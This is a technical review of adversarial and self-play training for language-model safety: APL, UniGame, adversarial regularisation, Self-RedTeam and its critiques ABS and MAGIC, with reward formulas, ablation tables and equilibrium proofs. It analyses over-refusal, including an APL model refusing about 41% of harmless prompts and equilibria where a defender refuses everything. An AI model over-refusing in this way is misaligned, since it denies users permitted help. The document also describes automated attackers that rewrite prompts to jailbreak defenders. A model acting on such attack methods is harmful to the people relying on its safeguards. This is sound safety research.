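Algebra shows which values of λ and which schedules are stable in the two-parameter game. Finding them for a real system requires training the model repeatedly, changing one setting at a time. Researchers have done this, at least in part, for a chat model, a model that both interprets and generates images, and classifiers that must not reveal their training data.

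### A coefficient inside the attacker's reward

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, trained the chat model Mistral-7B against an attacker that rewrites prompts. Their method, APL, starts from a public set of 42,537 prompts, each with a preferred and a dispreferred answer. The attacker begins as a copy of the same Mistral model and writes eight versions of each prompt x. APL scores each version x′ by how far it tilts the defender towards the dispreferred answer:

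$$R(x')=t_{\text{def}}(x')-\alpha\,t_{\text{ref}}(x')$$

A model's tilt t(x′) is the logarithm of the probability that it gives to the dispreferred answer y<sub>dis</sub>, minus the logarithm of the probability that it gives to the preferred answer y<sub>pre</sub>. The subscript "def" stands for the defender, and "ref" for the same model before training. The score comes from the models' own probabilities, so training needs no judge. The highest-scoring version x′<sub>w</sub> and the lowest-scoring version x′<sub>l</sub> form a preference pair for the attacker. The highest-scoring version also replaces the original prompt in the defender's data. Both players then train with the DPO loss, each with its own β:

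$$L_{\text{att}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta_{\text{att}}\,[\,h(x'_w)-h(x'_l)\,]\big)\big]$$

$$L_{\text{def}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta_{\text{def}}\,[\,h(y_{\text{pre}})-h(y_{\text{dis}})\,]\big)\big]$$

As before, h compares the model in training with its reference. Training runs for 30 rounds, and in each round both players take 8 optimiser steps on 1,024 prompts, so the update ratio is one to one.

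The coefficient α sets how much to discount the original model's weaknesses. At α = 0, the attacker gets full credit for a prompt that would have worked just as well before training, while at α = 1 it gets credit only for what has changed since then. DPO uses only the ranking of the prompts, so α affects training only when it changes that ranking.

When α is 1, every prompt scores zero before the first update because the defender and the reference are still the same model, so the first ranking is arbitrary. After that, R equals h(y<sub>dis</sub>) − h(y<sub>pre</sub>), so the highest-scoring prompt is the one with the highest defender loss. The two players then compete over a single quantity, as in a zero-sum game. With any other α, their aims differ slightly.

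Wang and colleagues ran an ablation that changed only the attack reward, and the zero-sum setting had the lowest safety score. For safety, GPT-4o ranked the trained defender's answers against the original model's by harmlessness on 60 prompts. For utility, GPT-4 compared the two models' helpfulness on a standard set of ordinary prompts, with a correction for length. In both columns of percentages, 50% means the trained defender did as well as the original model.

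| Attack reward | Safety win rate | Wins out of 60 | Utility win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 75.00% | 45 | 44.94% |
| α = 0.1 | 71.67% | 43 | 47.77% |
| α = 0.2 | 83.33% | 50 | 46.52% |
| α = 0.4 | 71.67% | 43 | 48.08% |
| α = 0.6 | 73.33% | 44 | 45.44% |
| α = 1 | 65.00% | 39 | 48.72% |
| Separate reward model | 76.67% | 46 | 45.54% |

Safety is best at 0.2 and lower on both sides, but this peak rests on a single point. The other values below 1 all won between 43 and 45 comparisons. With 60 prompts, a win rate near 75% has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points, and Wang and colleagues do not state how many random seeds they used. The 83.33% at 0.2 is also their headline result for APL, and the best of several noisy scores is usually partly due to chance. A reward based on SimPO, a preference method that uses no reference model, also reached 83.33%, with a utility of 45.19%.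 There is therefore little reason to think that 0.2 is better than the other values below 1.

The gap of eleven prompts between α = 0.2 and α = 1 is harder to attribute to chance, and the formula may explain it. At α = 1, a prompt that exposes a weakness training has not yet touched scores zero, the same as a prompt the model has always handled well. The attacker is therefore not rewarded for finding old weaknesses, which are the ones safety training is supposed to fix. That setting also had the highest utility, as expected if its attacks put less pressure on the defender.

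### Separate limits on how far each side drifts

Wang and colleagues also tried four values of β<sub>def</sub>, from 0.01 to 0.3, with the same four values of β<sub>att</sub> and with a frozen attacker. Lower values of β<sub>def</sub> consistently made the defender more harmless. The best combination was β<sub>att</sub> = 0.03, which is inside the tested range, and β<sub>def</sub> = 0.01, the lowest value tested. An even lower β<sub>def</sub> might work better or might cause problems.

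Lower values of β help because the gradient of the DPO loss contains the factor σ(−βm), where m is the margin by which the defender favours the preferred answer more than the reference does. At a margin of 20, this factor is 0.45 when β is 0.01, but only 0.0025 when β is 0.3. With a low β, the defender keeps training on pairs that it already ranks correctly, so it moves further from the original model.

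That movement may also make the model refuse more harmless prompts. The final APL model refused 40.89% of 250 harmless prompts, compared with 20.00% for the original model and 29.33% after ordinary DPO. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the increase, but they don't report this rate for the other values of α and β. A refusal is a harmless answer, so a judge that ranks by harmlessness may reward it. Some of the advantage of a low β<sub>def</sub> could therefore come from over-refusal.

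The utility figures are also hard to interpret. In the β ablation, the highest utility was 54.88%, with a frozen attacker and β<sub>def</sub> = 0.01. The main results give 45.15% for what appears to be the same configuration. That gap of nearly ten points is larger than the spread of utility scores in the table above.

The frozen attacker also provides a comparison of update ratios, because it takes zero steps for each defender step. The defender trained with it won 80.00% of the 60 safety comparisons, two fewer than the 83.33% won by the defender trained with an updating attacker. On the HarmBench benchmark, however, a classifier found that four types of attack succeeded 14 to 20 percentage points more often against the defender trained with the frozen attacker. The safety win rate changed little despite this large difference in robustness, so it is a poor measure for choosing α, and the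 attack success rates would have been more informative.

Some of these findings may carry over to other models. APL also improved Llama-3-8B, which was much safer to begin with, but the safety win rate was only 56.67%. The ablations covered only Mistral. A low β<sub>def</sub> probably helps more widely, although the best value depends on the learning rate and the length of training. The coefficient α can be used only where the training data contain pairs of good and bad answers and the attacker's reward can draw on the defender's probabilities, so it has no equivalent for an attacker that receives only a judge's verdict.

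### When the defender learns faster than the attacker

A unified multimodal model both answers questions about images and generates them. *UniGame* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used the generating half of one such model, Janus-Pro-7B, to attack the answering half, called the defender. The attacker is a small three-layer network that adds a limited change δ to the model's internal representation of an image. The model's decoder turns the result into a new image, and the defender has to answer a question about it. A filter discards images that no longer match the text, and a buffer stores up to 50 of the hardest remaining ones for the defender to train on.

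The defender's loss has the familiar form of a clean part plus a weighted hard part:

$$L_U=L_{\text{clean}}+\beta\,L_{\text{buffer}}$$

Here β plays the role that λ had in the earlier sections and is not a KL penalty coefficient. Su and colleagues set β to 0.5 and found training numerically stable for values from 0.3 to 1.0. They say that about half of the defender's gradient then comes from hard examples. The weights alone would give these examples one third of the gradient, but the buffer keeps the images with the highest losses, which may explain the difference. The attacker maximises the defender's loss on the new images minus λ‖δ‖², where λ here sets how strongly large changes are penalised.

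The attacker has 2.1 million parameters, while the defender has most of the roughly 100 million trainable parameters, in adapters (small sets of weights added to an otherwise frozen model). Su and colleagues report that the defender's greater capacity can let it dominate and degrade the generating half. They restored the balance by giving the attacker a learning rate of 5×10⁻³ and the defender one of 2×10⁻⁵, a ratio of 250 to 1.

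They chose this ratio from nine pairs of learning rates, with ratios from about 25 to about 809. As the attacker's rate rose, the defender's fell, so the product of the two stayed close to 10⁻⁷. This is a good design. In the undamped two-parameter game with alternating updates, the stability limit depends on that product, so the sweep changes the balance between the players without also bringing training closer to the limit. (The game uses plain gradient steps, though, and UniGame uses a version of Adam.)

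Accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, peaked at 83.4%, compared with 79.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. The best setting was between the lowest and highest tested. The scores come from comparing the model's answers with human ones, so they don't depend on another model's judgment. Su and colleagues do not say how many seeds they used, which matters because some of their other comparisons differ by only a few tenths of a point. For example, accuracy was 82.5% with a buffer of 10 images and 82.7% without a buffer.

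The ratio of 250 is unlikely to suit another system, because it balances a new three-layer network against adapters on a trained model. Su and colleagues recommend a "slightly larger" rate for the attacker, but a factor of 250 is much larger. UniGame did improve several other models, including one built on Qwen2.5-VL, whose score rose from 60.4 to 66.4. This suggests that the method works on other models, though not necessarily with the same ratio.

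Making the attacker stronger helped only up to a point. The defender reached 82.8% with a two-layer attacker, 83.4% with three layers and 81.2% with four. Among limits on δ from 0.005 to 0.10, 0.02 worked best. At 0.005, the attacks exposed few errors, and the gain on a separate robustness test fell from 4.8 points to 1.7.

Accuracy also depended on realism. When the attacker changed the internal representation and no decoder turned the result into an image, accuracy was 78.9%, lower than without an adversary. Decoding the images raised it to 81.5%, and the filter and buffer added the rest of the gain. The attacker's changes are also so small that low-precision arithmetic can round away their gradients, so Su and colleagues computed the changes and the losses in 32-bit precision. Otherwise, an attacker could stop learning for purely numerical reasons, and someone might wrongly blame the coefficient.

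### Attack phases that run too long

Su and colleagues also varied the update ratio, with one generation update for every one, five or ten understanding updates. They report no separate accuracy for these three settings, and the table they cite for this sweep lists the nine pairs of learning rates instead. UniGame therefore provides a usable sweep of learning rates but only describes how the update ratio affects training.

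According to that description, the attack success rate levels off during a long attack phase, before the defender has adapted. The defender then has to catch up, and the two begin to oscillate. The oscillation fits the two-parameter game, where longer turns lower the limit on λ. The plateau also means that the later steps of a long phase are largely wasted, because an attacker that already succeeds nearly every time can learn little more from an unchanged defender.

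When the attacker overpowers the defender, the images become less realistic and accuracy on clean images falls. This is an example of hard-case overfitting. Su and colleagues recommend short alternating turns, and in their published algorithm the attacker and defender each take one step per batch.

### A coefficient in front of the attacker's gain

Adversarial regularisation has the simplest objective of the three systems and involves no language model. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr introduced it in 2018 to protect classifiers against membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a particular record was in the training data. Hospital patients, for example, may not want anyone to learn that their records were used to train a model. The attack works because a classifier tends to be more confident about records it was trained on.

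The defender here is the classifier f<sub>θ</sub>, and the attacker is a second network, h<sub>φ</sub>, that estimates the probability that a record was in the training data. As Kaplan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Cautionary Tale*, set out in their reanalysis of the method, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\; L(f_\theta)+\lambda\,G(f_\theta,h_\phi)$$

$$G=\frac{1}{N_T}\sum_{i\in T}\log h_\phi(i)+\frac{1}{N_R}\sum_{j\in R}\log\big(1-h_\phi(j)\big)$$

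L is the classification loss, T is the training data, and R is a set of reference records from the same source that the classifier is not supposed to memorise. The gain G is 0 if the attacker identifies every record with certainty and −1.39 if it always outputs one half. Hiding the training data from the best attacker can therefore lower the classifier's objective by at most 1.39λ. A larger λ should give more privacy and less accuracy.

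Kaplan and colleagues found that the original method did not minimise this objective. When Nasr and colleagues updated the classifier, they used only the term of G for the training data and left out the term for the reference records. The attacker still used both terms, so the game was no longer zero-sum. Kaplan and colleagues tested both the original method and a version that restored the missing term.

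They averaged every result over ten seeds. They measured privacy by running an attack and counting how often it correctly identified members and non-members, where guessing would be right half the time. This measure depends on the attack, but it needs no human or model as a judge because the correct answers are known. A neural-network attack gave similar results to the simpler attack they report.

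The coefficient λ controlled less than you would expect from the formula, and neither version let a user give up some privacy in one dataset for more in the other. In the original version, λ traded accuracy against the privacy of the training data, but the attack's accuracy on reference records always stayed below 51% at useful levels of classification accuracy. The missing term probably explains this, since the classifier never received a gradient from the reference records and so could not memorise them. With the term restored, changing λ raised or lowered the leakage from both datasets together.

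Kaplan and colleagues compared the method with a baseline that has no adversary and trains the classifier on a weighted average of the two losses: (1 − w) times the loss on the training data plus w times the loss on the reference data. They then measured how well each coefficient predicted the balance of leakage between the datasets. A correlation of 1 means that the coefficient predicts the balance perfectly in the expected direction, and a negative correlation means that leakage moved in the opposite direction.

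| Dataset | Values of λ tried | Correlation for λ | Correlation for w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 (shopping records) | 1 to 20 | 0.87 | 1.0 |
| Texas100 (hospital stays) | 1 to 20 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR100 (small photographs) | 0.000001 to 1 | −0.97 | 0.99 |
| All three together | | 0.07 | 0.84 |

The comparison favours w because w directly sets the mix of the two datasets, whereas λ trades accuracy for privacy. The correlation of −0.97 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation uses 1/λ, which took the values 1, 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000 on CIFAR100. The correlation therefore depends almost entirely on the last value, where λ is one millionth and the classifier has practically no adversary.

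There is no single best λ here, because each value gives a different compromise between accuracy and privacy. Values of λ also don't transfer well between datasets. Kaplan and colleagues chose the values for each dataset to show the method's full range of compromises, and they needed values from 1 to 20 on two datasets but mostly far below 1 on the third, the photographs. The λ = 10 used for the shopping records is well outside the range used for the photographs.

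The weighted-average baseline often did better with less computation. On the photographs, with almost no leakage from the reference data, adversarial regularisation classified 31.7% of test images correctly, and the attack was right 83.6% of the time. With training stopped early, the baseline classified 33.0% correctly and reduced the attack's accuracy to 63.6%. Even without early stopping, the baseline trained in under two minutes, compared with about 33 minutes for adversarial regularisation.

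### Twenty-two attacker updates for each classifier update

Kaplan and colleagues found that the released code for adversarial regularisation also departed from the schedule Nasr and colleagues had described for alternating between the two players. The code trained the attacker on 52 batches and then the classifier on two, and repeated this cycle 76 times over 20 rounds. In Kaplan and colleagues' view, such frequent switching made the procedure resemble a simultaneous update of both models.

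Those numbers imply a ratio of 26 to 1, but a bug in the code also made it use some batches more often than others. With the bug included, Kaplan and colleagues measured an effective ratio of about 22 attacker updates per classifier update. Someone who followed the paper without reading the code would have run a different schedule, and could easily have blamed λ for any difference in the results.

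In their own version, Kaplan and colleagues chose at random which player to train on each batch, with the attacker 20 times as likely to be chosen. This reproduced the results of the released code. The attacker trained on an average of about 20 batches between classifier updates instead of 52 in a row, so the length of its turn may matter less than the overall ratio, at least in this range. They also tried several combinations of the published description and the code, and got the best results when they switched between the players more often.

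They did not report a sweep of the ratio, so their experiments don't show whether 22 to 1 is better than 5 to 1 or 50 to 1. The figure is also specific to this attacker, which in the released code receives only a record's label and the classifier's confidence in each class. Training this attacker on one more batch takes little compute. A language model attacker has to write and test its prompts before every update, so 22 updates for each defender update would take far more compute.

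## Self-RedTeam: one model plays both sides

Self-RedTeam uses a single language model as both attacker and defender, whereas the systems in the previous section gave the two roles separate weights. The model writes an attack, answers it, and learns from both turns at once. Liu, Jiang and colleagues introduced the system in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), and their latest version appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They motivate it with a theorem about Nash equilibria. Two papers from 2026 have since criticised the theorem and the shared weights.

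### One training step

The training data are 26,000 plain prompts from the public dataset WildJailbreak, half of them harmful and half harmless. The attacker rewrites half of each kind, and the defender receives the rest unchanged. One training step runs as follows:

1. The program freezes a copy of the current model, which will generate all the text for this step.
2. For the prompts that need rewriting, the copy receives the attacker's instructions and a seed prompt. It reasons in private and then writes a new version that the defender is more likely to handle wrongly.
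3. The same copy receives the defender's instructions and the finished prompt, but not the attacker's reasoning. It reasons in private and answers.
4. A judge model, WildGuard-7B, decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal.
5. The program converts these three labels into a reward for each role and updates the one set of weights on both roles' turns together.

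This update is simultaneous because both roles' gradients come from text that the same frozen copy wrote. Neither role can train for longer than the other, so there is no update ratio to choose.

A rewritten harmless prompt should look suspicious but stay harmless. Such prompts are there to catch a defender that refuses whatever resembles an attack.

### The rewards

The core of the reward is zero-sum. The defender gains r<sub>harm</sub> for a harmless response and loses it for a harmful one. It also gains r<sub>refusal</sub> for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses it for doing the opposite. The attacker receives the negative of the total.

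| Prompt | Response | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | r<sub>harm</sub> + r<sub>refusal</sub> |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | r<sub>harm</sub> − r<sub>refusal</sub> |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −r<sub>harm</sub> − r<sub>refusal</sub> |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | r<sub>harm</sub> + r<sub>refusal</sub> |
| Harmless | Refusal | r<sub>harm</sub> − r<sub>refusal</sub> |
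| Harmless | Harmful answer | −r<sub>harm</sub> + r<sub>refusal</sub> |

The ratio of r<sub>refusal</sub> to r<sub>harm</sub> is the nearest thing in Self-RedTeam to a difficulty coefficient. Suppose the defender faces a prompt that is harmful with probability p, and that an answer would be harmful exactly when the prompt is. Comparing the average rewards, refusing pays better than answering when

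$$p>\frac{r_{\text{refusal}}}{r_{\text{harm}}+2\,r_{\text{refusal}}}$$

If the two rewards are the same size, the threshold is one third, so the defender should refuse some prompts that are probably harmless. A larger r<sub>refusal</sub> raises the threshold, but never above one half. This reward therefore encourages some over-refusal whenever the defender is unsure.

Two further rewards lie outside the zero-sum core. The attacker gains or loses r<sub>revision</sub> depending on whether its prompt keeps the seed's label, harmful or harmless. Without this term, the attacker could turn every harmless seed into a harmful prompt, and the defender would lose its practice in telling them apart. Both roles also gain or lose r<sub>format</sub> for keeping their reasoning separate from their output.

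### The update rule

The update uses REINFORCE++, a reinforcement-learning method that, like GRPO, needs no second network to estimate how good a text is. For role P, which is attacker or defender, the advantage of the token at position t is

$$A_{P,t}=R_P-\beta\sum_{i\ge t}\text{KL}_i,\qquad \hat A_{P,t}=\frac{A_{P,t}-\text{mean}_P}{\text{std}_P}$$

R<sub>P</sub> is the role's total reward for the turn, and KL<sub>i</sub> measures how far the model has drifted from its initial state at token i. β is 0.01. Liu and colleagues computed the mean and standard deviation over the batch, separately for attacker and defender turns, and found this separation particularly important for good performance.

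The separate normalisation also affects the balance between the roles. As in GRPO, dividing by std<sub>P</sub> nearly cancels any common factor in the attacker's rewards, so the balance depends more on how many turns each role contributes. The defender answers every prompt and the attacker rewrites half of them, so a batch has two defender turns for each attacker turn. Making the attacker more aggressive would require changing that ratio or lowering β for its turns.

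### Results

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and a version of that Llama model with its safety training removed. Each run took 200 steps and roughly two to four hours on four H200 processors. The final system mixes in supervised fine-tuning on 30,000 harmless prompts, with answers written by the original model, to keep the model good at ordinary conversation.

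The paper compared self-play with training the defender alone on a fixed set of prompts. The results for the 14-billion-parameter model are below. "Look-alikes answered" is the share of harmless but attack-like prompts that the model answered. AlpacaEval measures how often another model rates this model's answers above GPT-4o's on ordinary instructions.

| Training | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, HarmBench | Look-alikes answered | AlpacaEval |
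|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 13.1% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Defender only | 51.4% | 8.3% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Defender only, with chat data | 50.5% | 8.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, with chat data (final system) | 37.2% | 6.4% | 96.9% | 38.1% |
| Self-play, no private reasoning | 30.8% | 3.1% | 94.8% | 37.7% |

Self-play beats defender-only training on both attack benchmarks, with or without the chat data. Adding the chat data restores the AlpacaEval score but removes part of the robustness.

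The advantage is less consistent in the other models. With chat data, self-play did better than defender-only training on eight of nine measures of refusing harmful requests at 3B and seven at 14B, but on only three at 7B and two for the ordinary Llama model. Self-play did better on WildJailbreak's attack prompts in every model, but one would most expect an advantage there because those prompts come from the same dataset as the training seeds.

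Self-play also differs from the defender-only runs in two ways, because an attacker rewrites half of the prompts and keeps learning as it does so. Part of the gain may come from the rewriting alone.

The final system cut the success rates of attack methods that adapt to their target model by 31% on average. The reductions ranged from 9%, for multi-turn attacks on the 7B model, to about 50%. Models other than WildGuard judged these attacks, and training with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, improved eight of eleven safety scores. Both results make it unlikely that the defender merely learned to score well with WildGuard.

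For the attacker, the comparison was with one trained against a frozen defender. Its attacks became steadily more alike. In the end 86.3% of them used a single tactic, whereas no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the self-play attacks. By a count that weights tactics by how often they occur, the frozen-defender attacker had 1.9 and the self-play attacker 4.6. It also kept the seed's label only about 60% of the time. (A replication covered later measured how far separate attackers narrow.)

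Liu and colleagues also take perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, as evidence of novelty. The original model's perplexity was 24.7 on the self-play attacks and 8.6 on the other attacker's. This is weaker evidence than the count of tactics, because garbled text is also hard to predict.

The reported results differ between versions of the paper. The first version, from June 2025, reports attacks that are 21.8% more diverse than those from training against a static defender, measured by comparing vector representations of the sentences. The latest version reports 17.8%. The first also claims a 65.5% gain on WildJailbreak over defenders trained on static attacks. In the latest version's table for the 14B model, the attack success rate with chat data is 26% lower than for the defender-only model.

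### What private reasoning contributes

Because each role's reasoning is hidden, the defender has to judge a prompt by its text, as it would with a real user. Liu and colleagues credit the reasoning with more varied attacks and fewer unnecessary refusals. The second effect is large for Llama. Without reasoning, the trained model answered only 52.8% of the harmless look-alikes, compared with 93.6% for the final system.

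The case for reasoning is weaker for Qwen. At 14B, the version without reasoning was safer than the final system on both benchmarks in the table, and its AlpacaEval score was almost the same even though it used no chat data. *MAGIC*, which trains two separate models, requires private reasoning only from the attacker, because requiring it from the defender made the defender worse at ordinary tasks.

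### The equilibrium theorem

The theorem concerns a simplified game in which the defender maximises a reward r between −1 and 1 and the attacker minimises it:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\ V(\pi_A,\pi_D)$$

Here π<sub>A</sub> and π<sub>D</sub> are the two players' strategies, and V is the average reward r over the attacker's prompts y<sub>A</sub> and the defender's responses y<sub>D</sub>. An unsafe response scores −1. A safe one scores zero or more, and a plain refusal scores zero. By the theorem, if the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to every possible prompt scores at least zero and is therefore safe.

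The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the defender responds unsafely to some prompt at equilibrium. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's reward to −1. An equilibrium attacker does at least that well, so the defender's equilibrium reward must be −1. But the defender could score zero by refusing everything, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

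The argument assumes that the defender always gives the same response to a given prompt. But a language model samples its responses, so the argument shows only that the average reward for each prompt is at least zero. Suppose a helpful answer to some prompt scores 0.5 and an unsafe one scores −1. A defender that answers unsafely one time in three averages exactly zero. If the attacker already keeps the defender's average reward at zero with other prompts, it gains nothing by switching to this one, so this can still be an equilibrium. The gap affects only prompts that have a helpful, safe answer, because when no response scores above zero, an average of zero rules out unsafe responses.

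### A defender that refuses everything

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2026) points out that a useless defender can satisfy the theorem. If the attacker sends only prompts on which no safe response can earn a positive reward, the defender can do no better than refuse, for a reward of zero. If the defender refuses every prompt, the attacker can't do better by sending different ones, because they all yield zero. Neither gains by changing its strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The defender here is like the timetable model in the earlier example that sends every passenger to the ticket counter.

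At the other extreme is an ideal defender, or oracle, which refuses malicious prompts and answers all others as helpfully as possible. It is also in equilibrium with an attacker that sends only malicious prompts, and its reward against that attacker is also zero. The two defenders differ only on prompts that this attacker never sends, so they get the same score. La Malfa and colleagues add that if the attacker changes a small share δ of its prompts, the expected reward changes by at most 2δ. A defender facing an attacker that sends almost only malicious prompts therefore gains almost nothing by learning to be helpful.

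This is a sound objection to the theorem, but it does not apply to the reward that Self-RedTeam uses, where a refusal does not always score zero. As the table of rewards shows, every prompt has a response worth r<sub>harm</sub> + r<sub>refusal</sub>, which is a refusal if the prompt is harmful and a harmless answer if it is not. Against a defender that refuses everything, the attacker would gain by sending harmless prompts, so the pair is not an equilibrium. At any equilibrium of this core game, the defender must earn the full reward on every prompt, because the attacker would otherwise switch to a prompt where the defender earns less. This property is stronger than the one the theorem states, but it assumes that the judge's labels are right and that the defender can adopt any strategy.

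In the appendix to the latest version, Liu and colleagues try to connect the theorem to their full reward. They treat the format and faithfulness rewards as soft versions of constraints:

$$\text{attacker: }\min_{\pi_A}\ \mathbb{E}[r]+\lambda\,\text{Reg}(\pi_A),\qquad \text{defender: }\max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}[r]-\lambda\,\text{Reg}(\pi_D)$$

Reg measures how badly a player breaks its constraints. Here λ sets the weight of that penalty and doesn't change how much an attack counts. As λ goes to infinity, the players obey the constraints exactly, and Liu and colleagues state that the theorem then applies unchanged. But the proof requires that the defender be able to switch to refusing every prompt, and one of their example constraints forbids refusing harmless prompts. Under that constraint, the proof has to assume that a different fallback exists, such as a defender that refuses harmful prompts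 and answers the rest safely.

### Whether training reaches an equilibrium

The theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training converges to one, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Their results show that training didn't reach an equilibrium, where every prompt should get a safe response. Attack prompts from WildJailbreak still succeed against the final 14B model 37.2% of the time and against the 3B model 53.9% of the time.

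During training, nearly 100% of the defender's responses to its own attacker were harmless. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that training approaches the safe region. Given the benchmark figures, it seems more likely that the attacker had stopped finding the defender's remaining weaknesses.

### Shared weights and self-consistency

La Malfa and colleagues think that the shared weights are what weakens the attacker. With one set of parameters θ, the two roles' gradients add up to

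$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r(y_A,y_D)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_D\mid y_A)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_A)\big)\Big]$$

The first term makes highly rewarded responses more likely. The second has the opposite sign because the attacker is trained to lower r. When the defender resists an attack, r is positive, so the update makes the safe response more likely and the attack prompt less likely. When an attack succeeds, the update to the same weights makes the attack more likely and the response that let it succeed less likely. La Malfa and colleagues argue that these changes conflict and that the model ends up writing attacks it can already handle, which they call self-consistency.

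The two-parameter game shows the extreme case of weight sharing, in which x and y are a single number z and both players update it. The defender's step changes z by −η(a + λ)z and the attacker's by η(λ − a)z, so the total change is −2ηaz, which doesn't depend on λ. With damping, z moves to zero at the same rate for every λ, and without damping it doesn't move. Sharing the parameter removes the outward spiral that made simultaneous updates diverge, but only by cancelling the attacker's pressure. The same cancellation may be why shared weights make training more stable.

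In a real model the cancellation is only partial, because the two roles receive different instructions and a network with billions of weights can behave quite differently under each. La Malfa and colleagues mention the instructions in a footnote but leave them out of the derivation, which makes the roles look more alike than they are.

The derivation also leaves open which way the interference goes. Let g<sub>D</sub> and g<sub>A</sub> be the gradients that the defender's and the attacker's turns contribute. To first order, a defender step of size η changes the attacker's expected reward by

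$$\eta\,\big(g_A\cdot g_D-\lVert g_D\rVert^2\big)$$

The second term is the ordinary effect of facing a better defender, and it would also appear with separate models. Only g<sub>A</sub>·g<sub>D</sub> comes from sharing one model. If it is negative, learning to defend makes the model worse at attacking. It could also be positive, so that learning to defend improves attacking, as might happen if both roles rely on recognising what makes a prompt harmful. The algebra therefore shows a possible cause, but measurements of the attackers are needed to tell whether it matters in practice.

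### Separate adapters for each role

La Malfa and colleagues propose an alternative, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), which freezes the original model and trains two small sets of additional weights, one for each role. These are low-rank adapters (LoRA), which add the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix and so have few parameters. The largest adapter for the 14B model has about 250 million parameters, or 1.8% of the model. The instructions and the judge are the same as in Self-RedTeam. Since the roles no longer share trainable weights, g<sub>A</sub>·g<sub>D</sub> is zero.

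The attackers did become stronger. On 100 harmful seeds against the original Qwen model, with GPT-5.4 as the judge, the success rates were:

| Attacker | Target | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Original model | 18% | 9% |
| ABS | Original model | 35% | 24% |
| Self-RedTeam | ABS defender | 6% | 6% |
| ABS | Self-RedTeam defender | 17% | 18% |

With 100 seeds, each gap between the two methods is about 2.5 to 3 standard errors. The first two rows are better evidence about the attackers, because both attackers face the same target. In the last two rows, the gap could come from a stronger attacker or a weaker opposing defender.

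The ABS attacks were longer than Self-RedTeam's (an average of 251 tokens at 7B, compared with 90) and repeated each other's wording less, but they were about as similar to one another in meaning. At 7B, the ABS attacker wrote out private reasoning in only 19% of cases, compared with 99% for Self-RedTeam. Its attacks still succeeded more often, so a strong attacker apparently doesn't need the reasoning.

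How much the defender benefited depended on the model's size. The figures are attack success rates, except in the last row, which counts the measures of harmful refusal on which ABS did better than Self-RedTeam.

| | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, original model | 94.9% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| WildJailbreak, Self-RedTeam | 88.5% | 72.6% | 66.1% |
| WildJailbreak, ABS | 72.1% | 75.6% | 70.6% |
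| HarmBench, Self-RedTeam | 15.6% | 15.6% | 5.6% |
| HarmBench, ABS | 8.8% | 15.6% | 9.3% |
| ABS ahead, out of seven | 7 | 3 (one tie) | 2 |

ABS is clearly better at 3B, but the shared model is ahead on five of the seven measures at 14B, which would be surprising if shared weights always led to a collapse. Perhaps a larger network has room to keep the roles separate, or the small adapters limit what a large defender can learn. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, because ABS uses separate weights for each role and also trains far fewer weights than Self-RedTeam. A run in which both roles share one adapter would help to distinguish them.

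ABS preserved the 3B model's reasoning ability better than Self-RedTeam did. Average accuracy on five reasoning benchmarks was 74.5% for the original model, 73.8% after ABS and 67.1% after Self-RedTeam. At 7B, it is unclear which method causes more over-refusal, because the paper's tables give different figures for ABS. The ABS model answered 88.4% of harmless XSTest prompts according to one table and 91.5% according to another, while the Self-RedTeam model answered 88.8%.

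Separation also made training somewhat less stable. La Malfa and colleagues report that LoRA training sometimes failed and the model produced nonsense, typically a single repeated punctuation mark, and that larger models needed careful tuning to avoid this. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, moved from Llama to Qwen without changing the learning rate, the batch size, the KL coefficient or the weight of the chat data.

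### A guarantee for each response

*MAGIC* also objects to shared weights. Its theoretical contribution is a different notion of equilibrium. In a subgame perfect Nash equilibrium, the defender must give a best response to every prompt, including those that the attacker never sends:

$$\pi_D^{*}(\cdot\mid y_A)\in\arg\max_{\pi_D(\cdot\mid y_A)}\ \mathbb{E}_{\,y_D\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid y_A)}\big[r_D(y_A,y_D)\big]\quad\text{for every } y_A$$

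The attacker then chooses its best strategy given how such a defender responds. By the theorem, every response the defender could sample at this equilibrium is safe, whereas Self-RedTeam's theorem covers only the average.

The proof considers one prompt at a time. Let M be the highest reward that any response to the prompt can earn. A refusal or another safe fallback earns at least zero, so M is at least zero. A defender averages M if it gives only responses that earn M. If it gives a lower-scoring response with any positive probability, its average falls below M, so it isn't playing a best response. A defender that plays a best response therefore gives only responses that earn M, and these are safe because M is at least zero.

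Requiring subgame perfection also rules out a defender that refuses everything, provided that a helpful answer to a harmless prompt earns more than a refusal. Such a defender may be part of a Nash equilibrium if the attacker never sends harmless prompts. But refusing isn't a best response to those prompts, so the equilibrium isn't subgame perfect.

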